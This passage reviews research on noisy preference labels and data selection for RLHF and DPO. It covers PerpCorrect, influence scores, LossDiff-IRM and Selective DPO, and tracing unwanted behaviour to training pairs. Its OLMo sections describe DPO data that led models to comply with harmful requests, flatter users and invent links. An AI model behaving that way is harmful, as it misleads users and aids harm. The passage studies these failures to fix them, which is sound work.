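Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, developed a method called PerpCorrect that, like influence scores, relies on a small set of trusted pairs. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For each pair it calculates

$$D = \log \mathrm{PPL}(x, y_w) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(x, y_l).$$

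A high $D$ means that the supposedly preferred response is less likely under the model than the rejected one, which suggests a wrong label. With an ordinary language model, $D$ can't separate correct labels from wrong ones, because its values cluster around zero for both. Kong and colleagues therefore first train a copy of the model with DPO on about 50 clean pairs, so that it assigns higher probability to good responses.

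Reversing a label changes the sign of $D$. The method therefore assumes that correctly labelled pairs follow a normal distribution centred at $-m$, and wrongly labelled ones a mirror image centred at $+m$, both with standard deviation $s$. It estimates these values and the share $\varepsilon$ of wrong labels from the data. The two weighted curves cross at

$$D^* = \frac{s^2}{2m}\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

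and the method flips every pair above this threshold. How well this works depends on how far apart the curves are. With 20% wrong labels and $m = s$, flipping would leave about 11% of the labels wrong. With $m = 2s$ it would leave under 2%. To push the curves apart, the method adds the pairs it is surest about to the clean set, after correcting their labels where necessary, and trains the copy again. It repeats this several times.

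Kong and colleagues tested the method by randomly flipping 10% to 40% of the labels in two datasets. The table shows results for Llama2-7B on Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic's data with 12,066 training pairs.

| Share of labels flipped | DPO | DPO with noise-adjusted loss | DPO after PerpCorrect | PPO reward model | PPO reward model after PerpCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
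| 20% | 82.6% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 93.9% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 40% | 53.2% | 90.5% | 94.9% | 86.3% | 93.2% |

The last two columns contain no evidence about the policy. For PPO, Kong and colleagues evaluated only the reward model, measuring how often it scored the preferred test response higher. For DPO, they describe the measure as the policy's win rate against the preferred test responses, but they call it "reward accuracy" and name no judge, so it may reflect how well the policy ranks existing responses rather than how well it writes new ones.

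Most of the improvement for DPO was available without finding a single wrong label. The noise-adjusted loss, known as rDPO, needs only an estimate of the overall error rate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss for the opposite one. If labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average of this expression equals the DPO loss on the correct label. At 40% noise, the adjusted loss accounted for 37 of the 42 points that PerpCorrect gained over ordinary DPO. On the other dataset, OASST1, the adjusted loss did worse than ordinary DPO at every noise level with phi-2, a smaller model, while PerpCorrect improved the result by 4 to 16 points. Cleaning pair by pair can therefore help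 where a general correction does not, and any test of influence-based cleaning for DPO should include the adjusted loss as a baseline.

Larger clean sets gave better results, but the gains were small beyond 30 pairs. With 40% of the labels flipped, the result was 81.4% with ten clean pairs, 94.2% with 30, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200. Min and colleagues likewise found that about 50 well-chosen validation pairs were nearly enough for influence scores. PerpCorrect doubled the total training time, from about 12 hours to 24.

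Random flips suit this method particularly well because each planted error is a good pair with its label reversed. Flipping the label back is therefore the right repair, and the mirrored curves are the right model. But the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2 often had poor prompts and two weak responses. For such pairs, $D$ could take either sign, and neither label would be worth learning from.

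## Influence scores computed on DPO's own loss

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so developers can compute influence scores on the policy itself, without a reward model. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used such scores to select training data, then evaluated the text that the resulting policies wrote. Their method raised the win rates of two eight-billion-parameter policies by about six percentage points on one benchmark, while training on random subsets of the same size brought little or no gain. This comes closer than any of the experiments so far to testing whether influence scores can lead to a better policy. But the method removes between 36% and 48% of the training data, including the pairs with the most helpful scores as well as the most harmful ones, so it selects data more than it corrects errors.

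### The score of a DPO pair

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, as for a reward model, except that $\Delta$ is now the implicit reward margin. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the policy's log-probability for the preferred and the rejected response. The reference policy doesn't change during training, so it drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,(g_w - g_l).$$

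The influence formula also needs the inverse Hessian. Zhang and colleagues replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the loss is equally curved in every direction. The score then reduces to the dot product of the training pair's gradient and the validation gradient. They also leave out the minus sign, so in this section a high score marks a helpful pair and a negative score a harmful one, the reverse of the convention so far:

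$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big\langle v,\; g_w - g_l\big\rangle, \qquad v = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{val}}\big[\sigma(-\Delta)\,(g_w - g_l)\big].$$

The vector $v$ is the direction that lowers the validation loss fastest. The inner product measures how far a step that favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ moves in that direction. The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ shrinks as the policy learns the pair. The next table shows the effect with $\beta = 1$ and invented values for the inner product.

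| Training pair | Inner product | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car2Go pair, which contradicts the validation set | −1 | −2 | −0.88 |
| Pair unrelated to the validation set | 0 | any | 0 |
| Pair that agrees with it, already learned | 1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Pair that agrees with it, not yet learned | 1 | −2 | 0.88 |

A score near zero can therefore mean that a pair is irrelevant or that the policy has already learned it. At the start of training, every margin is zero and every weight is one half, so developers have to train the policy for a while before the weights differ between pairs.

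Using the identity matrix is a large simplification. It reduces the score to the gradient similarity that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tried on reward models, where removing the pairs ranked most harmful did no better than removing pairs at random.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) instead defines influence for DPO as the distance by which a flipped label shifts the fitted parameters. This measure needs no validation set, but because a distance has no sign, it can only measure how much a wrong label disturbs training, not whether a particular pair helps or harms.

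### Why the method keeps the middle

Zhang and colleagues first checked which scores correspond to useful data. They took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they scored all training pairs, split them into thirds and continued training from that checkpoint on each third separately.

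Training on the lowest-scoring third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero, as the scores predicted. With the highest-scoring third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, although the average margin kept growing. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily while raising the margin. Overlapping subsets, each with 60% of the data, gave similar results.

Loss and average margin can rise together if training raises the margin a lot on a few pairs and lowers it slightly on many others. Suppose ten test pairs each have a margin of 0.5. If one margin rises to 6 and the other nine fall to 0.2, the average margin rises from 0.5 to 0.78 and the average loss from 0.47 to 0.54. The loss on a pair can't fall below zero, so the increase to 6 lowers the total loss by only about 0.47, while the nine small declines raise it by about 0.12 each, or 1.1 in total. Zhang and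 colleagues interpret this as overfitting to a narrow set of pairs.

They blame noise in the validation labels. If some of those labels are wrong, every training pair's score contains an error, which tends to be larger for pairs with large gradients. Those pairs are also the most likely to have extreme scores. This is a good reason to distrust extreme scores, but it doesn't explain why high-scoring pairs should do worse than middling ones, because under the same assumptions the noisy scores are still positively correlated with the true ones.

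A simpler explanation is that influence is a local estimate. When the policy was trained on the highest-scoring third, the test loss fell at first, which is all that the score predicts. It rose only after repeated training on the same pairs, fewer than 1,700 of them, had moved the policy further. Either way, Zhang and colleagues adopted a "truncated" influence function, which keeps a pair only if its score lies between a lower and an upper cutoff. Their experiment measured loss and margins on 300 existing pairs, so it provides no evidence about generated text.

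### Two cheaper scores

Computing exact scores for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one H100 GPU for the one-billion-parameter model, and the scores weren't concentrated in a few layers that could stand in for the rest. For larger models, Zhang and colleagues use two substitutes that need no gradients.

The "loss difference" compares the current policy with a copy that has had further training on the validation set:

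$$\mathrm{LossDiff}(z) = \ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta_{\mathrm{val}}; z).$$

If learning from the validation set also lowers the loss on a training pair, the pair probably agrees with the validation set. For a single, very small step $\theta_{\mathrm{val}} = \theta - \eta\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)$, a first-order expansion gives $\mathrm{LossDiff}(z) \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell^{\top}\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}$, which is the influence score times the learning rate $\eta$. In practice the model copy takes many steps, but the correlation with exact scores was still 0.77 on Qwen3-0.6B.

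The other substitute is the implicit reward margin, which needs no validation set. Its correlation with exact scores reached 0.67 on Llama-3.2-1B but fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. The DPO formula may explain the drop. Early in training, a negative margin often marks a pair that contradicts the general pattern and has a negative score. Once most margins are large, the weight drives the scores towards zero, and a larger margin no longer goes with a higher score.

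The final method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both measures fall in their middle ranges. After one epoch, the overlap between its selection and that of exact truncated influence was 0.78 on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.77 on Llama-3.2-1B, and it fell to about 0.67 on both after five epochs. Two random selections would overlap, on average, by the share of the data that the larger one keeps, so 0.67 would be well above chance if each selection kept a third of the pairs, but close to chance if each kept 64%.

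In most of the main experiments, each measure alone kept 80% of the pairs and the two together kept 64%. Two unrelated filters would also leave 64% (80% of 80%), whereas two good approximations of the same score should mostly drop the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that the measures make different errors, which cancel out when the measures are combined, and the results favour the combination. On Llama-3.1-8B, using both gave a win rate of 84.0%, compared with 82.4% for the loss difference alone and 76.9% for the margin alone.

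### Win rates of the trained policies

The main experiments used 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs for training and 12,227 for validation, with labels based on GPT-4's ratings. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ordinary dialogues, trained it briefly with DPO to compute the two scores, and then trained it for two epochs on the selected pairs. Qwen3-32B judged the Llama and Qwen policies, and GLM-4-Plus judged the Pythia ones. Neither judge had labelled the data. The win rates below compare each policy with the same model before DPO, counting ties as half a win.

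| Policy | Pairs kept | UltraFeedback, all pairs | UltraFeedback, selected | AlpacaEval, all pairs | AlpacaEval, random subset | AlpacaEval, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77.61% | 83.97% | 78.41% | 75.93% | 87.08% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 61.41% | 67.32% | 63.85% | 64.12% | 71.52% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 70.53% | 79.62% | 67.05% | 64.03% | 76.03% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 65.88% | 78.49% | 66.17% | 68.16% | 76.43% |
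| Pythia-410M | 56% | 75.25% | 86.14% | 73.51% | 76.62% | 85.16% |

The paper's headline average improvement of 13.58% is relative. In percentage points, the gains on UltraFeedback are 6.4 for Llama, 5.9 for Qwen, and between 9 and 13 for the Pythia models. With 1,000 test prompts, chance variation in the prompts would not normally produce differences this large. The random subsets also rule out shorter training as the explanation for the improvement, which matters because DPO policies can peak well before the end of a run.

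Exact influence scores were tested only on the smallest model, Pythia-410M. Selecting pairs by truncated influence raised its win rate on UltraFeedback from 75.25% to 85.42%, about the same as with the substitutes that need less compute, while a random subset reached 76.03%. This result comes closest to answering the question directly for DPO. The model's responses were still poor. The judge's average rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 2.81 with all the pairs to 3.13 with the pairs chosen by exact influence.

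Several comparisons suggest that the full-data policies are an unreliable baseline. Adding the 12,227 validation pairs to Llama's training data lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 78.41% to 73.24%, although more pairs from the same source should have helped a little or made no difference. Training Qwen on the validation pairs alone, a quarter as much data, raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 63.85% to 67.81%, about half the gain from selection. Zhang and colleagues conclude that UltraFeedback contains many low-quality pairs. But the validation pairs should contain a similar proportion of them, so variation between runs, or training settings that didn't suit the larger dataset, could explain the results equally well.

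They also chose the cutoffs after comparing results on the same benchmarks, which biases the evaluation in the method's favor. They call the win rates length-controlled, but the controls they describe are a 512-token limit on responses and an instruction to the judge to ignore length.

The discarded pairs appear to be worse than average. A Llama policy trained only on them beat the model it started from 64.25% of the time on UltraFeedback. Training on the validation set, which is smaller, gave 72.77%, so the lower result isn't due to a lack of data. But if most of the discarded labels had been wrong, DPO should have made the policy worse than its starting point. With Qwen, the discarded pairs gave 54.82% on UltraFeedback and 46.88% on Vicuna-Bench, which has only 80 prompts.

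### Noisy validation labels and rival methods

The method still beat training on the full data when Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the validation labels at random. Llama's win rate on UltraFeedback was 79.02% and Qwen's was 63.90%. Random flips mainly shorten the validation vector $v$ without changing its direction, because the wrong labels partly cancel the right ones. A consistent error would change the direction, as happened when Min and colleagues switched from short to long preferred answers and nearly reversed their ranking. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that kind of error. Extending the validation set with pairs from two other datasets made no consistent difference.

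Simpler selection methods achieved part of the gain. One kept the 64% of pairs with the widest score gaps under a public 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. It gave Llama a win rate of 82.68% on UltraFeedback, only 1.3 points below LossDiff-IRM, and gave Qwen 64.19%, about half the improvement.

On Qwen, two other methods did better on some benchmarks. The "alignment potential" metric reached 67.84% on UltraFeedback, half a point more than LossDiff-IRM. RS-DPO, which uses a reward model to build pairs from new responses generated by the model, reached 74.07% on AlpacaEval and 71.90% on Vicuna-Bench, compared with 71.52% and 67.19% for LossDiff-IRM. LossDiff-IRM scored higher than both on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, and on all four benchmarks with Llama. Both other methods depend on an outside reward model, which LossDiff-IRM doesn't need.

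### Selecting pairs and correcting errors

LossDiff-IRM trains on less of the data than its discard rates suggest, because it sets aside a fifth of all the pairs for validation before discarding between 36% and 48% of the rest. The final Llama policy therefore trained on about 51% of the original pairs, and the Pythia-1.4B policy on about 42%. A developer with a small, expensive dataset might not want to lose that much of it. Min and colleagues needed only about 50 validation pairs to find planted errors, but those pairs all differed in the one feature the researchers were looking for.

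A validation set drawn from the same source as the training data also limits what the scores can detect. If GPT-4 consistently overrated confident but wrong answers, both sets would contain the same mistake, and the mislabelled pairs would look helpful. The scores can identify pairs that break the dataset's general pattern. These may be errors, unusual but legitimate preferences, or pairs that are hard to learn.

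Discarding good pairs can also hurt the trained policy. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) analyses a method that ranks pairs by an impact score and removes the top $K$ before DPO. It splits the distance from DPO on clean data into the bias from trimming and the effect of the flipped labels that remain. A larger $K$ can remove more flipped labels but may add trimming bias, and if the labels were clean to begin with, trimming can only add bias. Because LossDiff-IRM removes so many pairs, its success suggests that UltraFeedback contains many dispensable ones, and the method might do less well on a carefully curated dataset.

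Which pairs to discard may also depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the selections for different models overlapped only partly, with more agreement within the Pythia family than between families, and concluded that the quality of a preference pair depends on the model as well as the data. If they are right, developers can't clean a dataset once for everyone, because pairs that one team flags as harmful may be useful to another. Other studies have found much more agreement between models.

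### Easy pairs or difficult pairs

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that difficult pairs harm DPO even when their labels are correct. To measure difficulty, the team split the training data in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half and recorded its loss on the other. They did this three times and averaged the losses. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned held-out pairs in a similar order, so difficulty seems to be largely shared between models.

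Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier pairs, from easiest to hardest. On UltraFeedback, they kept the easiest half. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Training on the easy pairs in shuffled order worked about as well. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. They also chose the 50% cutoff using the same 805 prompts, although with a different judge.

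They also tested whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled. Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset didn't prevent the drop in quality, and flipping the labels that a strong reward model disputed in UltraFeedback raised the win rates by less than one point. They conclude that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. But flipping also wouldn't help if about half the labels were wrong, because about half would still be wrong afterwards. The results therefore rule out mostly reversed labels but not random ones.

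An experiment with Qwen-2.5 models gives the capacity explanation better support. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. This could also reconcile the shared learning order with Zhang and colleagues' claim that useful pairs differ between models. Mostly the same pairs may be hard for different models, but some models may be able to use more of those pairs than others.

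Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margin, as measured by an outside preference-tuned model. The DPO loss falls as the margin rises, so these are high-loss pairs, the kind that Selective DPO removes.

They argue that the policy learns most from pairs with large gradients. Among pairs with a positive margin, the weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is largest when the margin is near zero. But they rank by the signed margin, so negative margins come first. If more than 10% of the pairs have negative margins, the selection will consist entirely of pairs on which the outside model disagrees with the label. When Wang and colleagues ranked Anthropic's pairs by reward-model gap, the labels at the negative end were mostly wrong.

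Even so, models trained on the selected pairs performed decently. Qi and colleagues used the pairs to train a two-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Reward model, all pairs | Reward model, selected 10% | Policy, all pairs | Policy, random 10% | Policy, selected 10% |
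|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 78.1% | 75.9% | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.6% | 75.2% | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

Few experiments measure the effect of the same selection on both a reward model and a policy. On three of the four datasets, training on the selected pairs instead of the full data produced a less accurate reward model but a policy that was about as good or better. A developer who judged the selection by reward-model accuracy would have rejected it on those three datasets. However, policy training didn't use the reward model, so the result doesn't show that a worse reward model can train a better policy.

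The advantage over random selection is small, between 0.9 and 1.3 points. With 805 prompts, chance can move each win rate by nearly three points in either direction, although the selected pairs did better than random ones on all four datasets. On Skywork, a random tenth of the data also beat the full set, so most of the gain there came from using less data. Selective DPO's gains are much larger, at 7 to 12 points, so the evidence for removing difficult pairs is stronger than the evidence for selecting them.

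Qi and colleagues also tried three different pairs of models for measuring difficulty. The resulting reward models were 74.9% to 75.9% accurate, and they infer from this that models rank difficulty similarly. But similar accuracy doesn't prove that the selected preference pairs were the same, since different subsets can be equally good.

The alignment potential metric avoids the problem with negative margins. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, designed it to favour pairs on which a reward model sees a clear difference and the policy doesn't yet:

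$$M_{AP} = \big|r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big| - \big|\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big|.$$

In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's implicit reward was 5.5 points higher for the correct answer. Without the absolute values, the metric would be 11.7 and the pair would look extremely valuable, but with them it is 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. GPT-4 agreed with more of the labels among the top-scoring pairs when the metric included the absolute values.

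Huang and colleagues trained two policies on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores, mainly with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. The policies beat others trained on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. Selecting by the reward model's gap alone or by a small implicit margin alone also helped, but less. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives a theoretical bound on DPO's convergence that improves when training favours large-margin pairs that the current policy already ranks correctly. This is an argument against selecting small margins, but faster convergence on the training loss doesn't necessarily produce better answers.

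### Implicit-reward accuracy and generated text

Developers often monitor a DPO run by tracking the share of held-out pairs with a positive implicit reward margin, which is the DPO version of reward-model accuracy. Selective DPO improved both this accuracy and the win rate. One can also improve without the other, because the implicit reward measures how likely a response is under the policy relative to the reference policy, not how likely it is in absolute terms.

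Suppose the reference policy is 100 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, and training reduces this to 20 times. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward margin is $0.1 \times \log 5$, or 0.16, so the pair counts as correct even though the trained policy is still 20 times as likely to write the rejected answer.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, therefore measured "ranking accuracy", the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Well-known models that had been through preference tuning, including Llama 2 7B Chat, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. The team proved that if the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response is higher by $c$, DPO corrects the ranking only when the loss on that pair falls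 to

$$\ell \leq -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

Every pair starts with a DPO loss of 0.69. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to about 0.40 to correct the ranking of a pair whose rejected response the reference policy favors by $c = 7$ in log-probability, and to about 0.05 if $c = 30$. Large gaps are plausible for long responses, because their log-probabilities add up over many tokens. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's data, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the margins on pairs already ranked correctly.

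The margin can also be positive when training has made the preferred answer less likely. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth, the margin is again 0.16, but the policy must be writing something else more often. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports this problem in agents that use software tools. Across 16 DPO configurations, the most useful sign of a good checkpoint was whether the preferred responses had become more likely than under the reference policy. Accuracy and margin were less informative.

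Validation loss, the quantity that influence scores predict, has the same weakness. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares simulated policies and shows that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the policy moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling, but the win rate declined. At that stage, a training pair could lower the loss on held-out pairs, and so get a helpful influence score, while making the policy's own answers worse.

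## Tracing unwanted policy behaviour to training examples

Developers can start from an unwanted behaviour in the trained policy, such as agreeing with a stereotype or answering a harmful request, and use attribution to search for the training examples behind it. They can then test the whole chain from preference pair to generated text by removing those examples, retraining the policy and checking whether the behaviour changes. Researchers have done this for DPO, with clear success on refusal of harmful requests and much less on other behaviours. For PPO, existing methods trace behaviour either to the preference pairs used to train the reward model or to the responses the policy generated during training, but they don't connect the two.

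### Five behaviours before and after RLHF

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters before and after tuning them on about 100,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred responses, and then either PPO or DPO. The table gives average changes relative to the untuned models.

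| Behaviour | Average change | Stage with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Up 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Choosing the true answer to a question | Down 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Revealing private information | Up 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Recognising that an action is wrong | Failures down 31% | All stages helped |
| Writing toxic text | No clear change | None |

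The changes in the first and fourth rows may share a cause. Yes is always the correct answer in the ethics test, where the model must judge whether an action is wrong, and always the biased answer in the stereotype test. A policy that had only learned to answer yes more often would therefore look both more ethical and more biased. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data made the models more likely to agree with users.

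The last column matters for cleaning because a developer who cleaned the data only for the reward model or DPO would leave most of the increase in stereotyping in place. Most of that increase arises earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the preferred responses.

To trace these changes, the team used DataInf, the same approximation that Min and colleagues used to find planted label errors. They used pairs of the model's own responses, from before and after a training stage, in place of a human-labelled validation set. A training example gets a high score if it pushed the model towards the change the team had observed. The loss is the ordinary next-word loss on the preferred response for supervised fine-tuning, and the DPO loss for DPO.

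Behaviour is harder to trace under PPO, because the policy is trained on its own responses and not directly on the preference pairs. Li and colleagues therefore computed the scores on the reward model, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Each score estimates how a preference pair changed the relative rewards that the reward model assigns to the policy's earlier and later responses. It leaves out how often the policy sampled each kind of response, the KL penalty and the length of training, which also affect whether PPO moved the policy from the earlier kind to the later. But because the score uses the policy's own responses, it is closer than a score based on a fixed validation set to the policy-level influence score derived earlier.

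The team also computed the scores on a simplified copy of each model, because DataInf works best when training changes only a small set of added weights and they had trained all the weights. They compressed the change in each layer into a product of much smaller matrices and used those matrices to compute the gradients.

There is little evidence that the scores are right. The team scaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and averaged them for each behaviour. Most averages were positive, and they take this as support for the method. But for PPO on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average for truthfulness was −0.017 even though truthfulness had fallen. They interpret low and negative averages as a sign that a few examples caused most of the change. If both high and low averages are consistent with the method, the averages are weak evidence for it.

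Li and colleagues also picked out examples that looked harmful, including one where the question asks how to steal an identity and the answer recommends malware, and found that the scores mostly matched their intuition. They suggest removing such examples, but they didn't retrain a policy without them, so their study doesn't show that removal would have changed any of the five behaviours.

### Harmful replies in OLMo 2

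As Min and colleagues did, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests attribution on planted examples, using harmful data, hidden triggers and contaminated knowledge. But finding planted examples doesn't show that removing the top-ranked examples from a real dataset would change the model's behaviour.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri ran that test on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the model's preference data and its versions from before and after DPO.

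After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the request included a formatting instruction. When asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused every time before DPO and complied 95% of the time after. Without the word limit, it always refused, both before and after DPO.

To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activations. Let $h(x,y)$ be the average activation over a response, measured in the version of the model from before DPO. They took 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions and averaged the difference between the harmful reply and the refusal. They then compared each preference pair with this average, called a probe:

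$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[h(x', y_{\text{harmful}}) - h(x', y_{\text{refusal}})\big], \qquad s(z) = \cos\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l),\; p\big).$$

A pair scores high if its preferred response differs from its rejected response in the same way that the harmful replies differ from the refusals. The score measures this resemblance and, unlike an influence score, doesn't estimate how the pair changes the model. Two checks suggest that the resemblance is meaningful. Adding $p$ to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, again only when they included a formatting instruction. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive or explicit request while the rejected one declined.

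They compared the probe with three alternatives. The first was random removal. The second ranked pairs by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two responses. The third was LESS, which compares gradients and which they adapted to the DPO loss. Its validation set was the same 150 requests, with the harmful reply marked as preferred. LESS is the closest of these methods to an influence score.

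For each method, the researchers changed the data, reran DPO from the same starting model, and measured harmful replies to 120 prompts from real users. The table shows the largest reductions, relative to DPO on the original data.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful replies | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the probe | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
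| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse maths |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% | No significant change in maths |

This comes close to the direct test described at the start, and it includes the random-removal control. All three ranking methods reduced the harmful behaviour, so gradients of the DPO loss can be used to identify pairs whose removal changes the policy's text. The probe did better than the other two methods when 30,000 pairs were removed, but LESS and GPT-5-mini did better at the smallest removal size. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

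Flipping labels usually made policies worse in the benchmark by Yeh and Li, but here it reduced harmful replies more than removing the flagged pairs did. Most of these pairs seem to contrast a clear refusal with clear compliance, so flipping the label teaches the policy to refuse. The measure also counts only harmful replies, so any increase in refusals looks like an improvement.

Some of the swapped labels are open to dispute. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the rejected response is a refusal to write it. In a pair near the bottom of the ranking, the preferred response is a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, and many people would call that refusal the mistake. GPT-4o assigned the original labels by grading responses against a rubric. A reply that followed every formatting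 instruction may have scored well even when the request was harmful.

The 84% figure calls for more caution than the other two. Four ranking methods each gave a different set of four source models to drop, and the figure comes from the most effective set. If all 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would discard about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the probe's 30,000.

### Behaviours that filtering didn't fix

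In a larger study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of problem in Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. They tried to predict what DPO would teach a model before training it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that often match recognisable concepts. For each group of similar pairs, they measured which concepts appeared more often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.

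Their predictions for the dataset as a whole explained 90% of the variation in how features changed after DPO, and predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. They correctly predicted that DPO on Dolci would weaken the model's refusals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research, describes pairs in which the preferred response goes along with a harmful request presented as fiction. Ai2, which created Dolci, says that such pairs account for part of the decline in refusals (Ai2, 2026). *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that Olmo-3-7B's safety-related values also weakened during DPO, after strengthening during supervised fine-tuning.

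Bhalla and colleagues tested several remedies on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One was to filter the data. Another, reward shaping, leaves the data alone and changes the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y),$$

where $s_u$ measures how strongly a response expresses an unwanted concept $u$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Reversing the sign rewards a wanted concept, such as refusing harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only remedy that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Filtering can at most stop the data from teaching a behaviour, whereas shaping can push the policy the other way. Swapping labels probably beat removal in OLMo 2 for the same reason.

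The team had less success with behaviours tied to particular prompts. After DPO, the model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound physics questions, wrote an odd genre of fan fiction, recognised which benchmark a question came from, and invented links when asked for help with sensitive topics. The best remedy for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and the model still invented some.

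The fan fiction shows one way tracing can mislead. Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching preference pairs, but DPO still made the model more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of them in the supervised fine-tuning data. They suggest that the model had already learned the behaviour, and that other, related preference pairs were enough to strengthen it.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found the same difficulty in supervised fine-tuning data. They tried to remove behaviours such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used methods including language-model raters, probes and EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions, but for most behaviours none of these beat removing examples at random. The exception was refusal, which was also the behaviour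 in the clearest success with preference data.

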